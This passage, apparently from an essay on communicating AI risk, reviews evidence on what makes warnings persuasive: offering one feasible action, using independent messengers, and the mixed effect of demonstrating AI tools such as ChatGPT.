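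Of the ways to make a warning more persuasive, adding a feasible response has by far the most evidence, almost all of it from health. The results favour a single action over a lasting commitment, so a campaigner would do better to ask Ruth for one phone call to her representative than for years of activism. The action also has to be worth taking. An easy step that does nothing about the danger might calm people as well as a useful one, so a campaigner who cares about informing them should say how much difference the step is likely to make.

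There is little direct evidence that people find independent messengers, who have no AI product to sell, more convincing. The two scripts that Engagious tested differed in too many other ways to settle the question. No experiment seems to have given people the same catastrophic warning from an executive, a former employee and an independent inspector, though one would be cheap to run.

Showing people what AI can do teaches them only about the ability they see. It is an unreliable way to raise concern, since the British participants who used ChatGPT were less worried afterwards. That result might lead a campaigner who wants only to raise concern to stop giving demonstrations, but someone who wants people to judge AI accurately should continue them.
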